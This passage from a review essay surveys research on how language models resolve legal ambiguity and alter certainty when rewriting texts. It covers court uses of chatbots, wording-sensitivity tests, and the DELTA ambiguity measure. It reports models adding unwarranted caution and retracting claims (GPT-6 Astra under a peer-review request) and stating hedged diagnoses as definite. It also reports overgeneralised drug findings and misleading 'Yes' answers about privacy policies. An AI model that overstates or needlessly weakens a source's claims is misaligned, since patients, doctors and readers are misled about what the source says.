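Gur-Arieh and colleagues name nine harms. Some affect the person asking, who no longer has to weigh the readings, gets less practice at doing so, and may never learn that other readings exist. The model's own value judgment can also pass for a neutral fact, which they call "normative smuggling". Other harms build up across society. The power to decide what contested words mean moves from accountable people, such as judges, to AI companies. An early answer may become the default, different models may all settle on the same reading, and people may become less able to tolerate uncertainty. The ninth harm is a breakdown of shared meaning,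 and one form of it, "coalition fracture", matters most for deliberate ambiguity. If two governments signed a clause because each could read it differently, a tool that presents one reading as correct may undo the agreement.

People and institutions also resolve ambiguity all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models do it at enormous scale, that users tend to treat the output as final, and that nobody can appeal it as they could a court's ruling. They accept that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful. Their argument is conceptual and relies on examples and analogies, so it doesn't establish how often collapse happens or how much damage it does. The evidence for coalition fracture is especially thin.

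Gur-Arieh and colleagues also disagree with He and colleagues about what to do when interpreters differ. He and colleagues asked a panel of AI models whether responses complied with the written rules that developers use to train AI, some of which are very vague. To reduce disagreement, they rewrote the rules or told the models how to interpret them. Both methods made the verdicts more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chats. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise. The panel disagreed in 85 percent of scenarios on a rule about humanity's benefit, and they take this as a sign that reasonable people would disagree too.

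It makes sense for a company to rewrite a rule that it owns and wants to have one meaning, but a model summarising someone else's treaty would misreport the treaty if it made the rule clearer.

### The case for asking a model

Many American judges start from a text's *ordinary meaning*, the way an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. Their usual tools for finding it are dictionaries, which conflict and so let judges choose the one that suits them, and surveys, which are slow and expensive.

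In 2024 the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed using language models instead. According to *Judge AI* (2026), they asked several models about ambiguous contract terms and found that models can interpret what a term meant when the parties wrote the contract, and can help measure how ambiguous it is. Measuring the ambiguity would preserve it, because the judge would learn that the term is unclear.

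Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, tried the idea that year in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. A landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline, and his insurance covered only "landscaping". Two dictionary definitions didn't match Newsom's sense of the word, because one required natural features and the other required an aesthetic purpose. ChatGPT's definition matched it by including changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes". Newsom reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from text of every kind, from novels to comment threads.

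Human readers, too, can mistake the most interesting question in a case for the one that decided it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe *Snell* as depending on whether installing the trampoline was landscaping. But Scher explains that the court based its decision on the landscaper's insurance application, in which he had stated that he didn't work on playground equipment. Alabama law makes the application part of the contract.

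In *Deleon*, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The answers varied slightly but always required bodily contact or a device, which weighed against the court's ruling. Newsom agreed with the ruling anyway, and suggested only that models might help alongside dictionaries and other tools.

A more careful version of the idea collects many answers. Engel and McAdams (2024) argue that a distribution of replies is more useful evidence than the single reply a model considers best. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about the word "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the answers match. Because the survey dates from 2020, GPT-4o may also have seen its results in training, a concern Kruse discusses.

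### Nine ways to ask the same question

A judge learns little about a contract from a model's verdict if that verdict depends on how the judge words the question. In the largest test of this, *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. They asked about each scenario in nine ways that differ in form but not in substance.

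The table uses *Snell* as the example. For each scenario, a model's usual verdict is the one it gave for most of the nine wordings. The right-hand column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each wording produced the other verdict.

| Wording | Went against the model's usual verdict |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
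| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Option A: covered. Option B: not covered. | 39% |
| Option A: not covered. Option B: covered. | 24% |

Models gave the same verdict all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. For one version of Llama 70B, changing "agree that John is covered" to "agree that John is not covered" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

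Some of this inconsistency comes from trouble with negation, which is a different problem from lacking a stable interpretation of "landscaping". People struggle with questions like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" too. The models also varied a great deal. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Most of the others were small models with little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test Newsom's assumption that training on a vast amount of text is enough.

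The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each scenario. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the plain question, its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people said "covered". It predicted the majority's view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered", but the researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for its probabilities.

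One of GPT-4's misses involved Belinda, a sculptor whose insurance covered a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". She filled her bathtub with paint, and it leaked through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that the damage was covered, but only 17 percent of people agreed.

Whether 83 percent is good depends on how well courts do without the models. Purushothama and colleagues think a judge should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong about one time in six. But they also report a study by Martínez that makes the models look better. Martínez used terms from real American cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople 78 percent of the time, which he concluded was at least as often as the courts did.

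Newer models are mostly robust to changes in wording. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust, though its answers still didn't match human judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of this research, concludes that leading models are less sensitive to wording than small ones but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) treats inconsistent answers as a separate problem from answers that don't measure what ordinary people understand.

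A model could match the majority every time and still handle ambiguity poorly. If 18 of 30 people think John is covered and 12 don't, the majority verdict is "covered", but the most useful thing to tell a judge is that readers disagree. The people in the study could also answer "can't decide", while the models had to choose.

Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether legal text in eight Ninth Circuit cases was ambiguous. Its answers differed from the court's half the time. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. The court's answers are also debatable, since Justice Kavanaugh has written that judges differ over how clear a text must be before they call it unambiguous.

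### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) presents DELTA, a measure of ambiguity based on how far readers disagree when they apply a text to concrete cases. It doesn't involve asking anyone whether the text is ambiguous.

Each reader answers two questions about each case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. "Permitted and not prohibited" scores 1, "prohibited and not permitted" scores 0, and "neither" scores 0.5. If *m* is the readers' average score, the disagreement on that case is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which runs from 0 when everyone clearly agrees to 1 when opinion is evenly balanced. The DELTA score is the average disagreement over all cases.

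A hypothetical company, Harbour Storage, is choosing between two clauses for its contracts. Clause A requires customers to report damage "promptly", and clause B "within fourteen days". Four readers consider three customers. The first reports after one day, the second after ten, and the third by a letter posted on day 14 that arrives on day 16.

| Customer | Scores under A | Disagreement | Scores under B | Disagreement |
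|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports after one day | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Reports after ten days | 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Letter arrives on day 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

With just the first two customers, clause A scores 0.5 and clause B scores 0, so B is clearer. When the letter is added, both score 0.33. The score therefore depends on which cases the researchers choose, and Dong and colleagues stress that it can rank texts only if they are tested on the same cases with the same readers.

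The formula also separates two kinds of disagreement. For the customer who reports after ten days, half of the score comes from readers who can't tell what "promptly" implies and half from readers whose verdicts differ.

Recruiting readers is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which AI models generate the cases and simulate the readers. To check the simulated readers, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a precise ban on incitement, and applied them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy.

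The rankings from simulated and human readers correlated moderately, at 0.48, but with only 20 policies the true figure could be close to zero or above 0.7. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly did much worse, as did a measure based on how concrete the words are.

The difference matters because a text can sound clear and still divide its readers. In 1995 Quebec narrowly voted against sovereignty in a referendum whose wording left doubt about what a "yes" would have authorised. Dong and colleagues created 20 proposals modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but produced agreement, and the other ten sounded precise but relied on a contested term. DELTA separated the two groups perfectly, while the models' direct ratings ranked them almost in reverse. However, the researchers designed the proposals to make direct ratings fail and gave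 the simulated readers opposing views of the contested terms, so DELTA had a large advantage.

Real disputes would make a better check. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal on prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes argue afterwards about what the contract meant. An AI model scored each contract for clarity against a checklist. When a contract that later led to a dispute was paired with one that didn't, the disputed one could be identified from the scores about 75 percent of the time.

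### Does ambiguity win support?

If drafters use ambiguity to reach compromises, ambiguous proposals might attract supporters from both sides. Dong and colleagues looked for this in four online consultations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In each consultation, participants fell into two opposing groups. The researchers scored every proposal by its support in whichever group supported it less, so a high score required approval from both.

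More ambiguous proposals did not score higher in any of the four. In the consultation on energy they may have scored slightly lower, but that result depended on which proposals the researchers included.

A British experiment gave a similar result. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and an AI system wrote statements meant to capture their common ground. Ambiguity seems to have weakened support for the statements without reducing opposition. As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more agreed slightly or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed.

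This doesn't refute the compromise explanation. Negotiators need a text both sides can sign, and each side can tell its own supporters what it means. Members of the public who rate a statement online have no such reason to accept a vague one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may help elites bargain. They also measured ambiguity here with simulated readers, which they had compared with people only on the speech policies.

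### Privacy policies and legislation

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that roughly 75 percent of sentences in language model providers' privacy policies contain open wording such as "might" or "sometimes". One likely reason is that the companies' products change quickly, so a firm promise could soon become false.

In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of the engineering society IEEE and asked it questions a member might ask. One was "Can I opt out of data collection?" The policy lets users correct their data and unsubscribe from messages, but it doesn't mention refusing collection altogether. GPT-4o replied, "Yes, you can control the information IEEE has about you", and wrongly added that unsubscribing would stop the collection.

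Dewri also asked whether IEEE would erase a user's data under European law. GPT-4o again began with "Yes" and left out the legal exceptions. It described them when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer", so it had the information. These few chosen examples come from one older model and one policy, and they show only that the error occurs. Dewri also lists certainty inflation, such as turning "might" or "could" into "must" or "will", as a typical error.

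A model can mislead even when it preserves a source's vagueness. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) examined 368 chatbot answers and found 12 that uncritically repeated a company's reassuring marketing language, which annoyed some users.

Human readings are not always a reliable answer key either. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers compared their own answers about shops' privacy policies with a model's. Some disagreements arose from the researchers' mistakes, such as overlooking a retention period in an introductory paragraph. Others were harder to judge. For example, one shop offered to remove the details of customers who disagreed with a change to its policy, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a right to deletion.

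Antonakaki and Ioannidis asked Llama 3.3 to list the ambiguities in 20 Greek laws. It listed 312, while a simple search for phrases such as "reasonable period" found 214. Most of the extra ones were circular references and contradictory clauses, which a phrase search can't easily find. Legal experts had not yet checked the list, so some items may not be real ambiguities.

Luo and colleagues had a model explain 16 vague terms in Chinese statutes by reading past judgments. Reviewers rated its explanations about as highly as those by legal experts, but found them slightly less accurate. Each explanation covered where courts had and hadn't applied the term, and gave criteria for new cases. For "dwelling", a reader learns more from this than from a definition, because it shows which questions later courts have answered.

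### Accidental or deliberate?

Llama's list of Greek ambiguities mixes deliberate choices with probable mistakes. About 25 percent of the entries leave a decision to a minister, which legislators can hardly do by accident. Another 30 percent are mostly or entirely contradictory clauses and circular references, which are probably errors. The remaining 45 percent are vague terms, which could be either. For example, legislators may have written "reasonable period" to grant discretion deliberately, or because they didn't think about the deadline.

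What counts as a good answer depends on whether the ambiguity is deliberate. If two clauses contradict each other by mistake, a model can help by pointing out the error and suggesting what the drafters probably meant. If negotiators chose a phrase because they couldn't agree, they may have had no shared intention, and a model that suggests one takes a side. DELTA can't distinguish these cases, because readers may disagree just as much about a mistake as about a compromise. Telling them apart usually requires outside evidence, such as earlier drafts or the record of a debate.

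Most of these experiments also told the model what to look for or forced it to choose. Scher and the Greek researchers asked directly about ambiguity, and Purushothama and colleagues asked for a yes or a no. Dewri's questions come closest to testing whether a model will flag a problem unprompted, but the opt-out example involved a gap in the policy rather than an ambiguous phrase. A fuller test would use ordinary questions whose answers depend on phrases that negotiators are known to have left open.

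Software can sometimes flag ambiguity that models don't yet reliably point out on their own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to human policymakers as a borderline case. Because this method relies on the model's sensitivity to wording, it may work less well with newer models, which could give the same verdict on every paraphrase even when human readers would disagree.

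## Experiments on rewriting and summarising

Nearly all the tests so far ask the model a question. In rewriting experiments, researchers instead give it a text to paraphrase or summarise, then compare how firmly the original and the rewrite state the same claim.

### Comparing two versions of a claim

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, assume that every text expresses a level of certainty, *c*, between 0 and 1. The *certainty difference* is the rewrite's *c* minus the original's. If "the drug may cause headaches" had a *c* of 0.4 and "the drug causes headaches" had a *c* of 0.9, the difference would be +0.5. Their main measure is the share of rewrites with a nonzero difference, split into increases (certainty inflation) and decreases.

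Nobody can observe *c* directly. Earlier software scored each text on its own and gave high scores to almost everything, so it could hardly separate fairly certain texts from very certain ones. Belem and colleagues therefore estimate only the difference in *c* between the two versions. They label the versions "Text A" and "Text B" and show them to GPT-5.4 mini without saying which is the original. The model looks for signs of certainty in each and picks a point on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie, and if they differ only in strength, the milder one counts.

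To check this judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 of the pairs in the same way. They agreed only weakly with one another, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, one person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the mean of the other people's answers, while GPT-5.4 mini's correlated at 0.47. The model is therefore at least as good a guide to the general view as one more person. That is a modest standard, and a single verdict is weak evidence, but averages over hundreds of pairs are more reliable.

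*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) replaces the single comparison with six questions about a summary, including whether it omits words like "may", whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact, and whether it still attributes claims to the right people. The question about attribution covers a mistake that a certainty scale can miss. Ms Reyes was certain that her email counted from the moment she sent it, so a summary that attributes her argument to the court may sound no more certain than the original.

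### How often rewrites change the certainty

Belem and colleagues tested models on 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which contained a hedge or a similar marker. The models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for a patient. The table shows the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed in either direction.

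| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38 | 44 | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 58 | 31 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 75 | 29 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60 | 75 | 24 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 69 | 38 | 26 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised the certainty of both science and X-ray sentences 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the science sentences, but raised it three times as often as it lowered it on the X-ray sentences. Llama raised and lowered certainty equally often on the science sentences, and lowered it more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences.

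Models could make tentative sentences firmer more often than weaker simply because those sentences have more room to become firmer. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared tentative originals with an equal number of firm ones. On the X-ray sentences, models made 25 to 30 percent of the tentative ones firmer but weakened fewer than 16 percent of the firm ones. The lean toward firmer wording remained when the researchers compared rewrites of matched length, so shortening doesn't fully explain it either. They also tested whether models strengthen claims that the models already treat as true, and found no meaningful link.

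News style explains part of the effect. Claude and Gemini often switched to phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find". But when the same judge compared the findings with human-written news reports about them, it found a change in only 24 percent of cases. The comparison is rough because those journalists had other goals and may have known more about the research.

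In longer texts, such changes affected a smaller share of the claims. Across 500 research abstracts, 15 to 25 percent of the claims changed in certainty, and the models raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In complete X-ray findings, 2 to 5 percent of sentences changed in certainty. For these texts, the judge first had to find the matching claim in the output, and the researchers have not yet checked that step against human judgments.

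A text may also pass through several rewrites, as when one tool summarises a report and another simplifies the summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output to produce five successive versions, and compared every version with the original. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but the share of X-ray sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40 percent after five, while decreases in certainty stayed roughly constant for every model. The two kinds of text may differ because the X-ray sentences contained three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, leaving more to remove in later rounds, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

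### "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia"

A doctor may order another scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but start treatment after reading "pneumonia". In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a test around such phrases, with 1,200 hospital documents and 9,184 pairs of a *cue* ("possible") and its *target* ("pneumonia"). The cues have five levels: certainly absent, probably present, possibly present, indeterminate, and mentioned only as something to check, as in "rule out pneumonia".

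Models either summarised a document for the next clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Du and colleagues' five measures depend on what happens to a phrase in the original such as "possible pneumonia in the left lung".

| In the rewrite | Measure it affects |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia appears, in any wording | Raises the *target retained rate* |
| "There may be pneumonia in the left lung" | Raises the *uncertainty retained rate* |
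| "Pneumonia in the left lung" | Raises the *certainty assertion rate* |
| "Probable pneumonia in the left lung" | Raises the *partial certainty rate* |
| "It is unclear whether there is pneumonia in the left lung" | Raises the *over-hedging rate* |

The target retained rate is a share of all the pairs in the original. The other four rates are shares of only the pairs whose target is retained, so a model that deletes the mention of pneumonia does not lower its uncertainty retained rate.

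Du and colleagues gave each model a plain instruction and a "guarded" one, which told it to rely only on the source, add no new diagnoses, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table gives percentages of surviving pairs.

| Model and task | Same level, plain | Same level, guarded | Stated as definite, plain | Stated as definite, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43 | 63 | 42 | 25 |
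| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46 | 63 | 38 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44 | 56 | 38 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34 | 43 | 45 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39 | 46 | 43 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38 | 48 | 43 | 34 |

With the plain instruction, the models kept the source's level of certainty less than half the time. They usually erred by overstating it, and over-hedging was rare, at about 1 to 2 percent. The guarded instruction helped much more with summaries than with versions written for patients, and patients are least able to check a diagnosis against the evidence.

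The models also left out many targets. Claude Haiku's plain patient versions kept 33 percent of them, and 34 percent of those kept their level, so only about 11 percent of the original pairs were intact. Its guarded summaries kept 42 percent of the pairs intact. A summary has to omit things, but the patient version was supposed to preserve the document's meaning.

These rates are a rough guide to how often a word like "possible" disappears. More than a third of the pairs (3,233) are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which contain no doubt to preserve. Software extracted the pairs by fixed rules, and reviewers who checked 891 of them found that 82 percent were correct, so some apparent distortions may be errors in the test.

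Poor comprehension doesn't seem to be the models' main problem. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single cues and asked for their level, it got 78 percent right. It did best on "certainly absent" and worst on "possibly present". This resembles the reporting gap that Zyskind found with research questions. The two samples contained different mixes of levels, though, so the difference between their percentages is not a meaningful measure of the gap.

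### Claims that grow broader

A rewrite can overstate a source even when it keeps every "may". A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that it controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were taking certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this as showing that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary leaves out the comparison, the time limit and the details of who took part.

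The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), an earlier study of 4,900 summaries by ten models. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. A *generic* describes a whole category without saying how many members it applies to ("parental warmth is protective"). A present-tense conclusion presents what happened in a sample as what happens now. An action-guiding conclusion recommends something, such as a therapy. A summary *overgeneralises* if it contains a broad conclusion that the original lacks.

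Under this definition, changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" and adding a new treatment recommendation both count as overgeneralisations. The measure therefore counts many small changes along with a few dangerous ones, but it is easy to apply consistently. When an independent researcher labelled 100 of the texts without knowing who had written the summaries, the labels agreed closely with the original labels.

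Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). For example, if 20 of 100 human summaries had a broad conclusion and 80 didn't, the odds would be 20 divided by 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, or about 55 summaries in 100.

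In that example the models would overgeneralise a little under three times as often as the people. Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract describes the result as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will take to mean five times as often. The models were also compared with a high human standard. Press offices have more reason to exaggerate, and might compare less well with the models.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The models differed widely in how many of their summaries of those abstracts contained one. The table shows the numbers for a simple request and for a request that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

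| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Claude 2, the oldest Claude model in the study, scored 19 with the simple request, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between any Claude model and the original abstracts, but a rise from 20 to 40 suggests that Claude 3.7 overgeneralised somewhat. They also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model today.

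### Asking a model to keep the hedges

Asking for accuracy made most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralise more, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this.

Belem and colleagues had better results with three instructions to the model, added one after another: preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and do not change the level of certainty. With all three, the share of rewrites whose certainty changed fell from 64 to 42 percent for news and from 51 to 40 percent for paraphrases of scientific findings.

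The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, so the rewrites still leaned toward certainty. Only the third brought the two roughly into balance. But that balance is little help to someone reading a single rewrite, since about 40 percent of the rewrites still misstated how sure the original was. Du and colleagues' guarded instruction also mentioned uncertainty explicitly, and many errors remained. It seems sensible to mention certainty in the request and still compare the result with the source.

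The studies found conflicting effects of *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the word it rates most likely. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent, and most of the extra changes made the text firmer. The results could both be right, because the studies used different models and the first measured how broad a claim was, while the second measured how firm it was. Neither result justifies a general rule about temperature. Du and colleagues ran their models at zero, which may have made their rates somewhat higher than ordinary users would see.

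### Confidence labels in climate reports

Testing how well a model judges certainty is easier when the source labels it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, marks many statements with a level of confidence based on the evidence and on how much experts agree. Researchers can hide the label and ask a model to supply it.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models which of four confidence levels, from low to very high, the IPCC had given each of 300 statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49 percent right, compared with 36 percent for people who weren't climate experts. Most models guessed too high, especially on statements that the IPCC had marked low or medium. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer made it more overconfident without making it more accurate.

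With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 89 percent. The IPCC's reports are public and print the label right after the statement, so the model may often have found the answer instead of weighing the evidence. This is still useful to a user, because looking up the experts' confidence works better than guessing it.

Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, gave models the evidence that came before each conclusion in the IPCC's report. Across 612 conclusions with three possible labels, DeepSeek-R1 got 66 percent right, o3-mini 65 percent and GPT-4o 58 percent. Always answering "high" would have scored about 55 percent but missed every weaker label. Without the evidence, GPT-4o fell to 41 percent and the other two to 57 and 58 percent.

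Lu then asked the same models to write their own conclusions and state a suitable level of confidence. GPT-4o graded the results and gave almost perfect marks for the choice of confidence, averaging 4.87 to 4.98, apparently out of 5. The grader was probably too lenient, because models that mislabelled a third or more of the conclusions in the first test are unlikely to have done so well in the second.

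Both tests measure whether a model can work out or look up a level of confidence, not whether it keeps one that is already in the text. Human news coverage also suggests that keeping a source's stated confidence is not enough to report its findings accurately. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from IPCC reports and ten American and British news outlets. The news claims shifted toward the more severe end of what the IPCC had reported, mainly because outlets emphasised the larger figures within a range and less because they removed uncertainty. If a report gives a likely sea-level rise of 30 to 60 centimetres, an article can say "likely to rise by as much as 60 centimetres" without dropping a hedge.

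### Stronger models and added caution

Du and colleagues tested small, cheap models, as did Belem and colleagues in most of their experiments. Belem and colleagues also tried larger versions, with mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56 percent of news rewrites, well below Claude Haiku's 75 percent, but GPT-5.4 changed it in 46 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4 nano.

Even a single model, GPT-5.4, did not lean consistently toward certainty or caution. It raised the certainty of 15 percent of the news rewrites and lowered that of about 31 percent. On X-ray paraphrases it still leaned toward certainty, with increases in 16 percent and decreases in about 3 percent.

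In tests on the strongest models of late 2026, the results depended heavily on the request. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked each model to revise the paragraphs to hold up under peer review, then counted qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported and tracked what happened to each original claim.

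| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |

GPT-6 Astra retracted at least one claim in about 40 percent of the paragraphs that analysed results. In one case it replaced the original explanation of a result with a statement that the comparisons did not establish that explanation. But when Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish a paragraph, none added unsupported qualifications. A request for scientific accuracy that did not mention reviewers brought Astra's rate back to about 80 percent of its peer-review level.

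Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked a sample of Astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, of which 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. None of the 18 concerned a claim that both students thought the paper supported. The added qualifications were less often warranted. The students judged 60 of these from three models, most of them from Astra, and both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

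When a rewrite withdraws a claim for good reason, the paper's author may welcome the change, but it is an error for a reader who wants to know what the paper originally concluded. Liao and colleagues also counted cases where polishing added caution, so their counts don't show whether it made other claims firmer.

Published machine-learning abstracts have become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a 22.8 percent drop, after language models came into use. Researchers using models to polish their prose could have caused this, but so could a change in fashion or in the kinds of papers that conferences accept.

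### Does a summary need every qualifier?

People ask for summaries because they don't want every detail, so dropping a qualifier may be part of summarising well. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science easier to understand, and that readers often want to know what a result means for them rather than for the people in the sample.

Some qualifiers can mislead readers. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which the IPCC's wording could make people think that scientists disagree or that a prediction is implausible. The IPCC calls a large rise in sea level "unlikely" if its chance is below 33 percent. A summary that copies "unlikely" is accurate, but some readers may take it to mean that they needn't worry.

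That is a good reason to reword a qualifier, but not to delete it. "The chance is less than one in three" is as short as most hedges and harder to misread. Peters and Chin-Yee also argue that any broadening of the original is a fault when someone asks only for a summary. This seems too strict for a change of tense that misleads nobody. A better test is whether the reader might act differently without the qualifier, as they might if "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia".

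The need to leave detail out of a summary also can't explain much of the evidence. Belem and colleagues found frequent changes in paraphrases of single sentences, where the model had no reason to leave anything out. Du and colleagues found "possible" diagnoses stated as definite in notes for clinicians, who expect hedged language and use it to decide what to do next.

### How altered text affects readers

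Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had 70 people read either original product reviews or language models' summaries of them. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the original reviews. The researchers call this 32 percent more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 62 percent more likely to say they would buy.

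This result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the framing, for example from negative to positive. The models were small or old, and overall they changed the sentiment of about a quarter of the reviews. The experiment also measured a change of tone, which may affect people more than the loss of a single word such as "may".

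To test the effect of added caution, Liao and colleagues had four doctoral students read paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had either polished or revised to meet a reviewer's likely concerns. The students found the cautious versions harder to read and rated the authors' certainty at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the polished versions. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both, so the questions were too easy to show whether the extra caution obscured the meaning. AI reviewers, however, lowered their average overall score by 0.8 points out of 10 when another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications from the revised paragraphs.

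Neither experiment isolates the effect of removing a hedge from an otherwise unchanged text. Du and colleagues plan to study whether such changes affect what clinicians decide.

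## Benchmarks of faithful summarization and automatic checkers

The rewriting experiments above used measures built to detect changes in certainty. General faithfulness benchmarks check only whether the source supports what a summary states. A summary can do well on such a benchmark and still misreport what a court decided.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

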